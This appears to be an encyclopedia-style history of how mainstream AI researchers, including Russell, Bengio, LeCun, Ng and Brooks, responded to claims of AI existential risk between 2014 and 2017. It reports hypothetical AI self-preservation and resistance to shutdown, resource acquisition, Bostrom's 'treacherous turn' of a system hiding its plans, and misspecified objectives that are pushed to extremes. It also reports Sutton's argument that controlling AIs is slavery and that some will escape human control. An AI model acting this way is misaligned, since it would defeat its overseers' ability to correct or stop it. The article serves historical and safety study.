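# How mainstream AI researchers reacted to claims of AI risk, 2014–2017

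## What was claimed in 2014, and who was asked to answer

In 2014 several famous people from outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI), including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, warned that AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Reporters asked AI researchers whether this was true, and between 2014 and 2017 the researchers gave very different answers. A few had already been making the same argument, some thought the risk deserved a modest amount of research, and others found the idea faintly ridiculous.

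### The argument

The case has three steps: machines may come to exceed human ability, their objectives may not match ours, and the result may be irreversible.

Claims of AI risk usually start from human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that did it well enough could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, made this argument in the 1960s and called the process an "intelligence explosion", as the blogger Scott Alexander recalls in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. The outcome would be a superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The explosion is only a hypothesis,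 and superintelligence doesn't depend on it, since machines might also overtake people slowly.

The second step concerns the objective, the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This mismatch between what the designers wanted, a clean floor, and what they asked for is called value misalignment, and it can be expensive even in simple programs. In 2012 faulty trading code cost Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes. The code was not malicious, but it very efficiently did something its programmers had not intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute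 (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that studied the risk, used this case in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*.

Knight Capital could at least stop trading. The third step is the claim that people might be unable to stop a far more capable machine. It rests on instrumental goals, which are things worth having for almost any objective, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. A machine cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so a good enough planner has a reason to prevent that, even without fearing death. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) adds that a system too weak to resist its owners might hide its plans until it was strong enough, a possibility he calls the "treacherous turn". If that happened, people would have no chance to correct the mistake and try again.

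None of this depends on machines being conscious or hostile, or on their arriving soon. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, made the point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He expected human-level AI to arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but wanted research to begin anyway because he thought making such machines safe would take several decades. He conceded that the argument did not prove a serious threat. The technical problem might look easier after more research, or governments might solve it, as they had solved the problem of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

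### Where the public heard it

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, started much of the public debate with *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which came out in July 2014. The publisher's summary, in the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Our fate would depend in the same way on superintelligent machines. According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom first reviews the routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation and genetic enhancement, and judges AI the most plausible. He then models the growth rate of a machine's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Human developers supply the effort at first, but beyond a "crossover point" the machine supplies most of it. Each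 gain then adds to the effort behind the next one, so growth speeds up unless the difficulty rises as fast. Bostrom also argues that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. In Brundage's illustration, a machine as clever as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal. The last part of the book covers remedies, most of which Bostrom finds less safe than they look. Brundage was persuaded that the subject deserved serious research at once, though he thought Bostrom had hardly settled whether an intelligence explosion was plausible.

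Many more people heard the claim from Musk and Hawking. On 24 October 2014, answering an audience question at an MIT conference, Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also suggested national or international regulation and said "we're summoning the demon", a phrase that the University of Georgia's AI Institute (2015) blamed for much of the press coverage that followed. On 2 December, a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about his new communication software, which used a basic form of AI to predict his words. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans could not compete because their biological evolution is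 slow.

Critics soon pointed out that Bostrom, Musk and Hawking did not build AI systems, which was a fair reason to ask AI researchers what they thought of the claims.

### What AI could do, and what it cost

The AI researchers asked to respond had just had several very good years. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had brought rapid gains in labelling images and recognising speech. In February 2015 researchers at DeepMind, a London company, described a program that learned 49 Atari video games from only the screen and the score, and came close to or beat a professional human tester on more than half of them. In March 2016 the company's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. It beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, the following year.

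The failures were just as plain. DeepMind's engineers had to train the Atari program from scratch for each game. Transfer learning, which means carrying a skill over from one task to another, was "at best in the research phase" in July 2015, according to TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015), and a 22-layer network could still make silly mistakes about a photograph. Robots could barely open doors, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Researchers also disagreed about how far success at one narrow task counted as progress towards general ability. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that people who feared AI had confused the two. MIRI rejected this charge on Bostrom's behalf, since Bostrom had never claimed that AGI was close.

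Researchers also remembered the AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed after AI failed to meet inflated promises. Lanier (2014) describes the cycle in *The Myth Of AI*. Someone promises a car that drives itself everywhere, or a machine that can hold a full conversation. The product does part of the job, investors lose patience, start-ups fail, and people whose work had little to do with the promise lose their careers. Talk of superintelligence could sound like more exaggeration to anyone who had been through this, even when it was meant as a warning.

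AI was attracting large investments in 2014 and 2015. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for about $500 million by Slate Star Codex's figure, and DeepMind's founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. Facebook had opened its own AI laboratory, and deep learning had spread from Google to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter, according to Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. In December 2015 Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to a new non-profit laboratory, OpenAI, although they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Research on AI risk had much less money. MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and Musk's gift of $10 million for new research was several times their combined budgets.

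### Who counts as a mainstream researcher

Journalists often contrasted Musk and Hawking with "real" AI researchers without defining who counted as one. In his Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander counted full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, and respected scientists at large companies with good track records. He then named ten living researchers who qualified and had publicly taken superintelligence or its dangers seriously. His list refutes the claim that no real expert took these ideas seriously, but it doesn't show how common that view was, because he had looked for people who held it.

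His test works well if it also includes officers of the scientific societies, above all the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main society. The professors include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook, and Yoshua Bengio of Montréal, a leading figure in deep learning. The heads of industrial and private laboratories include Yann LeCun at Facebook, Andrew Ng at the Chinese search company Baidu, Oren Etzioni at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders. The society officers include Thomas Dietterich, president of AAAI in early 2015, and Eric Horvitz, a past president and a research director at Microsoft. Bostrom and the staff of MIRI do not meet the test, whatever the merits of their arguments.

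### The open letter of January 2015

Nearly everyone on that list signed the same open letter. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had helped to found, drafted it and circulated it at a closed conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015, where Musk discussed an intelligence explosion on stage (McMillan 2015, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the letter on 11 January with just over 70 signatories, and the count on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* later passed 8,000. The signatories made a mild request for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and the letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". In the accompanying research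 agenda, Russell and colleagues began with jobs, law, weapons and the checking of software, and came to human-level systems only in the second half. There they argued that some research was justified even if the chance of building such systems was not high, provided it was more than negligible, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also quoted an earlier AAAI panel whose members had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press was maligning their field, and he got it. Bostrom, Musk and Hawking signed, as did LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni, and a signature is therefore poor evidence of what the signer thought about human extinction.

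### The statements and the range of opinion

Statements people made in their own names are a better source for individual opinions. Ten such statements, most of them by researchers, show how the argument developed.

- November 2014: Rodney Brooks calls AI "a tool, not a threat" in a blog post that MIRI answered at length.
- November 2014: Stuart Russell replies to Brooks and others that the danger lies in capable decision-making, not in consciousness; MIRI reprinted the passage.
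- 2 December 2014: Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot, tells the BBC that people will stay in charge "for a decently long time".
- 11 January 2015: The Future of Life Institute's open letter appears.
- 30 January 2015: Yoshua Bengio suggests that AI may hit "a kind of wall" of growing complexity, in an interview that Brundage quotes.
- Summer 2015: Oren Etzioni calls the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker.
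- November 2015: The New Yorker prints, without his name, Andrew Ng's comparison of the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars.
- December 2015: OpenAI's founders write that AI should be spread as widely as is safely possible.
- 24 December 2015: Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, call their position "common sense".
- 2017: Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, calls Musk's warnings "alarmist" in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*.

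Russell was the most committed of the established professors. He expected control and safety to become as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion research. The founders of DeepMind took the risk seriously enough to negotiate with Google over it, and kept trying to build human-level AI, which Legg expected in the mid-2020s. AAAI's leaders focused more on near-term risk from systems already in use or soon to be in use than on long-term risk from machines at or above human level. Bengio doubted that intelligence could grow without limit but said that nobody knew enough to make more than an informed guess. Ng, Etzioni and Brooks thought the worry was premature or confused. Some researchers did not fit on this range from concern to dismissal. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), saw a significant chance of human-level AI within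 his listeners' lifetimes and told them that "conventional humans will be less important" afterwards.

Alexander thought the two camps were closer than the headlines suggested. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that two points kept coming up in press articles about sceptics: nobody was anywhere near human-level AI, and a ban on AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both, and reported that the leaders of the camp worried about AI risk did too.

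## Stuart Russell's case that AI must change its goal

Stuart Russell thought AI researchers had the wrong goal. They were trying to build machines that are good at achieving whatever objective someone gives them. He wanted them to build machines whose objectives match what people value, and he argued that humanity's survival might eventually depend on that change.

Critics could hardly say that Russell did not understand AI, as they could of Hawking and Musk. He had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, the head of research at Google, and had published more than 200 papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The magazine also credits him with drafting the open letter of January 2015, which he was the first to sign.

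### From a textbook section to public advocacy

Russell had been asking about the consequences of success for twenty years. He included a section headed "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of the textbook, from 1994, because people in AI did not seem to think about the question much. In the slides for a later talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he compared these researchers to the literary theorists in a David Lodge novel, who have no answer when someone asks "What if you were right?" In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and got the impression that most of the field was not interested in the long-term effects of major advances.

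That recollection comes from GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), the notes of a call with a charity evaluator that was looking into AI. By then Russell was on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He said that the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because progress had sped up and a marginally better algorithm could earn a company billions. He thought the main obstacle to research on the risk was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two, and expected them to need a few years after that to publish a framework and some useful results. He thought government funders such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, were likely to pay for research only after that. Musk offered money before government funders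 did, and by the end of March 2015 about 300 research groups had applied for a share of it, although there was still no agreed framework.

Later in 2014 Russell co-wrote a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with three physicists, Hawking, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They said that humanity would not respond to a message that aliens would arrive in a few decades by simply promising to leave the lights on, but that it was treating AI in roughly this way. In their view, the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can. The headline named only Hawking, so a reader could easily miss that one of the four authors worked in AI.

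In November Russell wrote a short essay that is his most compact statement of the argument. Over the next three years he repeated and extended it in a lecture to a packed room of physicists in March 2015, a public lecture at Cambridge that spring on containment and value alignment, and a TED talk in 2017. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) describes the Cambridge lecture. Russell also answered individual critics. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that Oren Etzioni had misconstrued his answer to a survey.

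### The argument

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) replied to a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's work. Lanier had called the fear of AI a mythology in which a superintelligence plays the role of a god. Russell agreed that many arguments for worry were bad, especially those based on extrapolating from faster computer chips or on machines waking up conscious and evil. Many of the contributors seemed to him to be answering those arguments and ignoring better ones from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

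Russell's own version begins with AI researchers' definition of a good decision as one whose expected result scores highly on an objective supplied by a human designer. The danger that concerned him comes from competence at making such decisions. This competence doesn't require consciousness, and the field was spending billions of dollars a year to improve it.

A machine's objective may leave out things people care about, because human values are hard to write down. Russell told GiveWell that training a machine by reward does not avoid the problem, since somebody still has to define when the machine gets the reward. In another essay for Edge, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips might invent astonishing technology along the way, but its decisions would still be stupid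 by any ordinary human standard.

Instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources then make the mistake harder to correct, because people who want to switch the system off or who need the same resources are in its way. Russell thought an internet connection would be more than enough for such a system, even without an army of robots, given how much people have done to one another with words.

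The last step concerns objectives that depend on only some of the quantities a system can affect. Russell wrote that a system maximising such an objective will often push the remaining quantities to extreme values. A made-up example shows why. A system divides 100 units of water between irrigation, *x*, and a river, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 100. Its objective counts only *x*. People care about both, and for simplicity the value to them is *x* times *y*, which is zero if either the fields or the river gets nothing.

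| Irrigation (*x*) | River (*y*) | System's score (*x*) | Value to people (*x* × *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Each unit of water that the system moves from the river to the fields adds one to its score, with no penalty, so it stops only when the river is dry. A weak system that moves at most 60 units does little harm, but a perfect one with the same objective destroys everything that people valued.

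Adding the river to the objective may not save it. If the system maximises *x* + 0.5*y*, each unit of water it moves to the fields still gains one point and loses half a point, so the river still runs dry. If the objective gives diminishing returns for extra water, the same underweighting does less damage: √*x* + 0.5√*y* is highest at 80 units for the fields and 20 for the river, which is worth 1,600 to people. The harm from a slightly wrong objective depends on the objective's mathematical form as well as the size of the error. Russell said that researchers did not yet understand the extent to which better decision-making would magnify small errors of this kind.

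The example also depends on the two uses competing and on the objective always rewarding more irrigation. If the objective were to supply 60 units of irrigation and no more, the system would have no reason to touch the other 40. Russell allows for such cases by saying "often", but his point about resources suggests that competition would be common, since energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any task.

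The psychologist Steven Pinker later raised the obvious objection that a machine this clever would surely understand what people meant, because interpreting intentions is part of intelligence (quoted in McAllester 2024, *AI Safety*). An answer can be drawn from Russell's essay on decisions. AI researchers, like economists, treat the objective as coming from outside the system. A machine could therefore understand perfectly what its owners wanted and use that knowledge only to predict what they would do next. Pinker's objection works for a machine built to act on people's intentions, which is the kind Russell was asking the field to build.

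Russell wrote that the case needed no proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", a line repeated in CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). He did not say that catastrophe was likely. His standard is very low and on its own would justify worrying about almost anything, but it is easier to accept because he was asking for research rather than a halt.

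Russell also did not think superintelligence was imminent, though he often recalled how quickly Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy had been proved wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that two or three big problems remained, and that he saw no clear obstacle to human-level AI once those were solved. One problem was planning with high-level actions. For example, a traveller thinks about booking a flight rather than about each of the billion or so physical movements that a trip involves. DeepMind's Atari program had no such high-level concepts, and did badly at games where a player must work out that they need to fetch a key before they can open a door.

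### The remedy

Russell proposed that the field aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of intelligence alone. He admitted that the phrase was deliberately provocative, since proof and human values hardly seem to belong together. He did not expect a machine to learn every human value, but he hoped researchers could prove that it would learn most of them and that whatever it missed could not make it very harmful.

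The machine would learn human values mainly through inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that raises a given score, while the inverse method starts from a person's behaviour and infers what score the person seems to be trying to raise. For example, a household robot sees its owner get up, grind some brown beans in a noisy machine, add hot water and milk, and look happier, and it infers that coffee has value to people in the morning. Russell joked that with an English owner it would learn the value of tea in all circumstances. The robot learns what its owner wants and helps to bring it about, without acquiring a taste for coffee itself.

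Russell was optimistic that machines could learn human values. Books, films and the web contain an enormous record of what people do and what others think of it, and machines could share what they learned. He did not think values were intrinsically harder to learn than anything else about the world. He also expected companies to pay for this work well before anyone built a superintelligence, because a domestic robot that cooked the cat when the fridge was empty and the children were hungry would ruin the market for domestic robots.

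There were also serious difficulties. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to their values. They also disagree with one another. Russell suggested that a machine might do nothing where values conflict, but conceded that this could be hard to arrange.

"Provably" was also an aspiration. Russell said it would be fairly easy to prove that the Atari program could never change its goal, because it can act only inside the game. A robot with an arm might tamper with the score itself, and ruling this out takes a harder proof. He saw a partial model in air traffic control. Engineers assume generous limits on how aircraft can accelerate and prove that none will collide, and the proof holds as long as real aircraft stay within those limits. There may be no general proof for programs that rewrite themselves. Alan Turing showed that no program can work out,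 for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Russell did not know how much this mattered for a machine that rewrites itself based on experience.

Russell also considered simpler safeguards, such as sealing the machine off from the world or letting it only answer questions. He doubted that a superintelligent question-answerer could work without some decision-making part to direct its computations. He told GiveWell that a system that could only check proofs would be less dangerous than one that acted, though people might still do dangerous things with its results.

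This is why Russell compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion. Fusion scientists do not regard containment as an ethical extra, and he thought AI researchers should see alignment the same way. He wrote "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" on a slide with a heading about critics who called people like him Luddites.

Russell did not want governments to regulate basic research. He thought regulation was infeasible, and misdirected given how much good AI could do. But he thought a treaty limiting autonomous weapons might still be possible, and he disputed the claim that nobody can control research by citing the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed to limit their own experiments with recombinant DNA. He also argued for an early start, partly because a global regulatory framework would take a long time to build if one proved necessary.

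In 2016 Russell began a research programme at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which he still directed when Ford interviewed him for *Stuart J. Russell*. It started from a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine play a game whose payoff is whatever the person values. The designers look for rules under which each player's best response to the other also gives the person the best result. The machine starts with a wide range of guesses about human values and avoids large risks, so it has a reason to observe and ask before doing anything drastic. Its uncertainty can also give it a reason to let people switch it off.

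In 2014 Russell was mostly warning about machines with the wrong objective. By his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he was describing robots that are uncertain about their objective. He kept to this idea in his later book *Human Compatible*, where he proposed that engineers stop building fixed goals into machines at all, according to the summary in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*.

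### Other senior researchers who took the risk seriously

Russell was not the only established researcher to speak in this way, but the others did not all share his remedy.

Steve Omohundro's views were the closest to Russell's. Omohundro was a former professor at the University of Illinois who had done notable work in machine vision. Russell took the point about survival and resources from Omohundro's paper *Basic AI Drives*. Slate Star Codex quotes Omohundro as wanting a science of "utility engineering" for designing objectives whose consequences people would welcome.

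Jürgen Schmidhuber of the University of Lugano, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, said in an online question-and-answer session that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. He had designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement by its original objective. This looks like the guarantee Russell wanted, and Schmidhuber agreed that it gave designers a chance to set the machine on the right path at the start. But other people could build Gödel machines with other objectives. The machines would compete, and the objectives best suited to the physical world would survive, even though they might not be the best for people. Russell's proposal does not address this problem, because a proof about one machine does not constrain its rivals.

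Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University also expected competition, but he was more speculative and offered less of a remedy. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* he imagined a society of software agents running on ever faster computers. To an outside observer, their society would speed up enormously, but the agents would not necessarily become more intelligent unless competition for computing power selected for intelligence. He thought one early effect might be a sudden fall in the value of an individual life.

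David McAllester, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves. In 2009 he put the chance of this at 10 percent within 25 years and 90 percent within 75. He told The New Yorker in 2015 that it felt like hubris to be 99 percent certain that the next fifty years would be safe. But he was less worried than Russell about the first human-level systems, which he expected to be safe and useful for testing ways to control later ones.

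McAllester's own proposal was a "servant mission", in which each machine would have one basic goal, to carry out a particular person's requests within the law. That person would remain responsible for what the machine did, and society could restrain the machines by changing the law. Such a machine would not need to learn humanity's values, but its owner may be selfish or cruel, so the proposal depends heavily on the law. McAllester was still teaching a version of the idea in 2024. He called that year's models safe because they did not pursue lasting goals of their own, but he expected people to build machines that did, for profit.

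Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta differed from Russell most. In *Creating Human-level AI*, his slides for a talk at a Future of Life Institute conference, he gave a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 10 percent chance that it would never come. His trend line for computer Go pointed to a machine champion in 2025, about nine years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In *The Future of AI*, Sutton (2016) again said that superintelligence was not imminent but might well arrive within our lifetimes.

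Sutton accepted the danger but rejected the usual response, which was to try to keep intelligent machines under control. He argued that this amounted to slavery, which was wrong and would also fail: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries." He told the audience that many of them were trying to make slavery work. He said that some AIs would be beyond human control and that people should prepare laws and institutions for sharing power with them. His slide says the AIs "will not all be under our control", but Slate Star Codex omits the word "all", which makes him sound more fatalistic than he was. In a later abstract, *The future of AI*, he opposed centralised control of AI based on fear or safety and called for decentralised cooperation. He was among the researchers who expected superhuman machines to upend human life, but his views are weak evidence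 of support for Russell's programme.

### Did colleagues agree in private?

Russell said he had more support than public statements suggested. Slate Star Codex quotes him as saying that senior people who had never publicly shown any concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". He does not name them in the quotation.

There is little independent evidence for this. The open letter does not help, since sceptics signed it too. The closest measure of researchers' private opinions is a 2016 survey that presented AI researchers with Russell's description of the problem. According to a comment in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, 39 percent called it an important problem. That is a minority, though far more than a fringe, and the figure does not separate senior researchers from the rest.

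Other evidence suggests less agreement with Russell. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a writer who was encouraged when Russell began to speak out recalls that most AI researchers did not want to hear about the risk. In public, some senior figures moved further from Russell. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he wrote that he was surprised when the report of AI100, a large study of AI's future, declared superhuman robots probably impossible. Russell may well have described his conversations accurately, but colleagues who shared his worry had more reason to raise it with him than those who thought it was silly, so his account could still overstate how many agreed.

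## The case for dismissal: Ng, LeCun, Bengio, Brooks, Etzioni and Littman

Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni and Michael Littman were among the best-known researchers who publicly rejected warnings about AI risk. All of them had spent years building AI systems, and they based their arguments on what those systems could and could not do. Before joining Baidu, Ng had founded the Google Brain project, whose network learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos. LeCun had worked on image recognition since the 1980s. Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Littman was a professor of computer science at Brown University.

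None of the six argued that human-level AI was impossible. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun called intelligent machines "clearly a matter of time", and Brooks later wrote that he would never have started working on AI if he thought it could not be done. Their objections were that nobody knew how to get from existing methods to human-level AI, that an intelligent machine need not have desires, that runaway self-improvement would hit physical and mathematical limits, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from nearer harms. These objections are independent, and not every researcher made all four.

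### No known route to human-level AI

Almost all the money that AI was making in 2015 came from supervised learning, Ng told Fortune in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world* (Harris, 2015). In supervised learning, engineers give a program many pairs of an input *x* and the correct output *y*, and the program adjusts itself until it can produce the right *y* for a new *x*. The input might be an email and the output whether it is spam, or the input a sound clip and the output a transcript. Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning". People also learn by observing the world without being given the answers, and computers had only rudimentary methods for doing that.

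Ng's best evidence was machine translation. In a 2015 interview with the website Fusion, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that translation programs had processed nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction as much. Ng inferred that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now".

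Ng told Harris that bigger computers and more data had driven much of the recent progress, and said that this was an unpopular opinion in universities. He compared the computers to a rocket's engine and the data to its fuel. But the translation programs had already used nearly all the available data, and they still did not learn as people do.

Bengio saw the same gap. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), he said people had to label huge numbers of street images by hand to show a driverless car which parts were road and which were pedestrians. Humans and animals do not learn this way, and he concluded that "We're missing something big." He thought researchers would have to combine deep learning with older work on reasoning and logic. By his test, a machine understood language if it could read a paragraph and give a reasonable answer to any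 question about it, which machines were still far from doing.

Brooks tried to explain why outsiders thought the gap was smaller. When a person does one thing well, we assume they can do related things too, which is usually true of people. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), he gave the example of a program that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who says this also knows roughly where the baby is and how a baby is put together. The program had only a rough probability that each pixel belonged to a baby. It might apply the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, and it would be useless for telling a robot where to hold a bottle. Brooks compared people who inferred runaway AI from such programs to people who see a more efficient car engine and expect warp drive.

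LeCun objected to extrapolating from recent progress. He told Piatetsky that when a new technique is working, research feels like driving down a motorway, but the driver is in thick fog and the motorway may be a car park with a brick wall at the far end. Researchers had made this mistake with several earlier techniques, and he thought they might be making it again with deep learning. He added that the start of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, looks very much like an exponential. In February 2015 he told IEEE Spectrum that apparently exponential progress was very likely to hit some limit, "physical, economical, societal", according to the excerpts in *Brains, real and metaphorical*.

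If *x* is the level of some ability and *k* a growth rate, exponential growth means that *x* rises at the rate *kx*, so each gain makes the next one larger. A sigmoid rises at the rate *kx*(1 − *x*/*L*), where *L* is a ceiling. The part in brackets is what LeCun called friction, and it is close to 1 while *x* is far below *L* and shrinks to zero as *x* nears *L*. In this made-up example, both curves start at 1 and at first roughly double every year.

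| Year | Exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

Nobody looking at real, noisy data in year 5 could tell which curve it followed. LeCun added that the singularity, the futurists' name for the moment when machine intelligence runs away, needs more than exponential growth. It needs a curve that approaches infinity at a particular date, which leaves no room for friction. His argument is a good reason to distrust confident extrapolation, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is, and a ceiling far above human ability would not be much comfort.

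When Tech Insider asked LeCun what stood in the way of human-like AI, he answered "We have no idea", and said this was why it was so hard to predict when it would arrive (Del Prado, in *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*). Researchers knew that birds and aeroplanes both depend on aerodynamics, but they did not know the equivalent for intelligence.

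### Intelligence is not will

Brooks thought that a malevolent machine would need intentions, and that nobody was building machines that had them. He made the case in a November 2014 essay, which also ran on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. In his view, deep learning could distinguish images of cats from other images, but it gave a machine no goals of its own.

His main example was the Roomba, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that has moved, and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors detect dirt rattling in the air flow, it circles the same spot until the noise drops below a set level. Yet it treats a person like any other obstacle, which even a sheep would not do, and it does not know that houses exist or that its job is to clean them.

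Baxter, a factory robot made by Brooks's later company, Rethink Robotics, had slightly more knowledge of people. A worker taught it a task, and it stopped and backed off if it bumped into someone. But it had no way to connect the person it had bumped into with the person who had trained it. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to give a robot the knowledge of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, because the technical difficulties were enormous and the benefits unclear. Researchers had made little progress on the decades-old problem of connecting a machine's words and symbols to things in the world. He wrote that if "we are spectacularly lucky", AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

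Etzioni separated intelligence from autonomy more sharply. In December 2014 he wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a clever enough computer will create its own goals (Etzioni 2014, *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI*). A computer virus acts on its own but is not intelligent, while the quiz-show computer Watson is intelligent within its speciality but has no autonomy. Etzioni thought that expecting AI to act for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Ng made a similar distinction when he told Garling (2015, *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*) that software was becoming more intelligent but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient.

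LeCun disagreed with Etzioni's view of AI as a tool with no wants, and expected some machines to have them. He told Del Prado that it was a misconception that AIs would have no emotions. Many probably would, he said, since emotions come from basic drives and the expectation of reward, but there was no reason for these to be human emotions. People want to survive, need food and therefore seek power because these drives are "programmed into our brain", he said in *Intelligent Machines* (Wakefield, 2015). Engineers would choose a machine's drives and could choose altruism, and LeCun trusted them to choose well.

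In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the whole post, which LeCun had marked as not really serious. LeCun added that if somebody did build a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow one solely to destroy it. He reasoned that, with equal computing power, the narrow AI should win because the general one would have to devote some of its effort to taking over the world.

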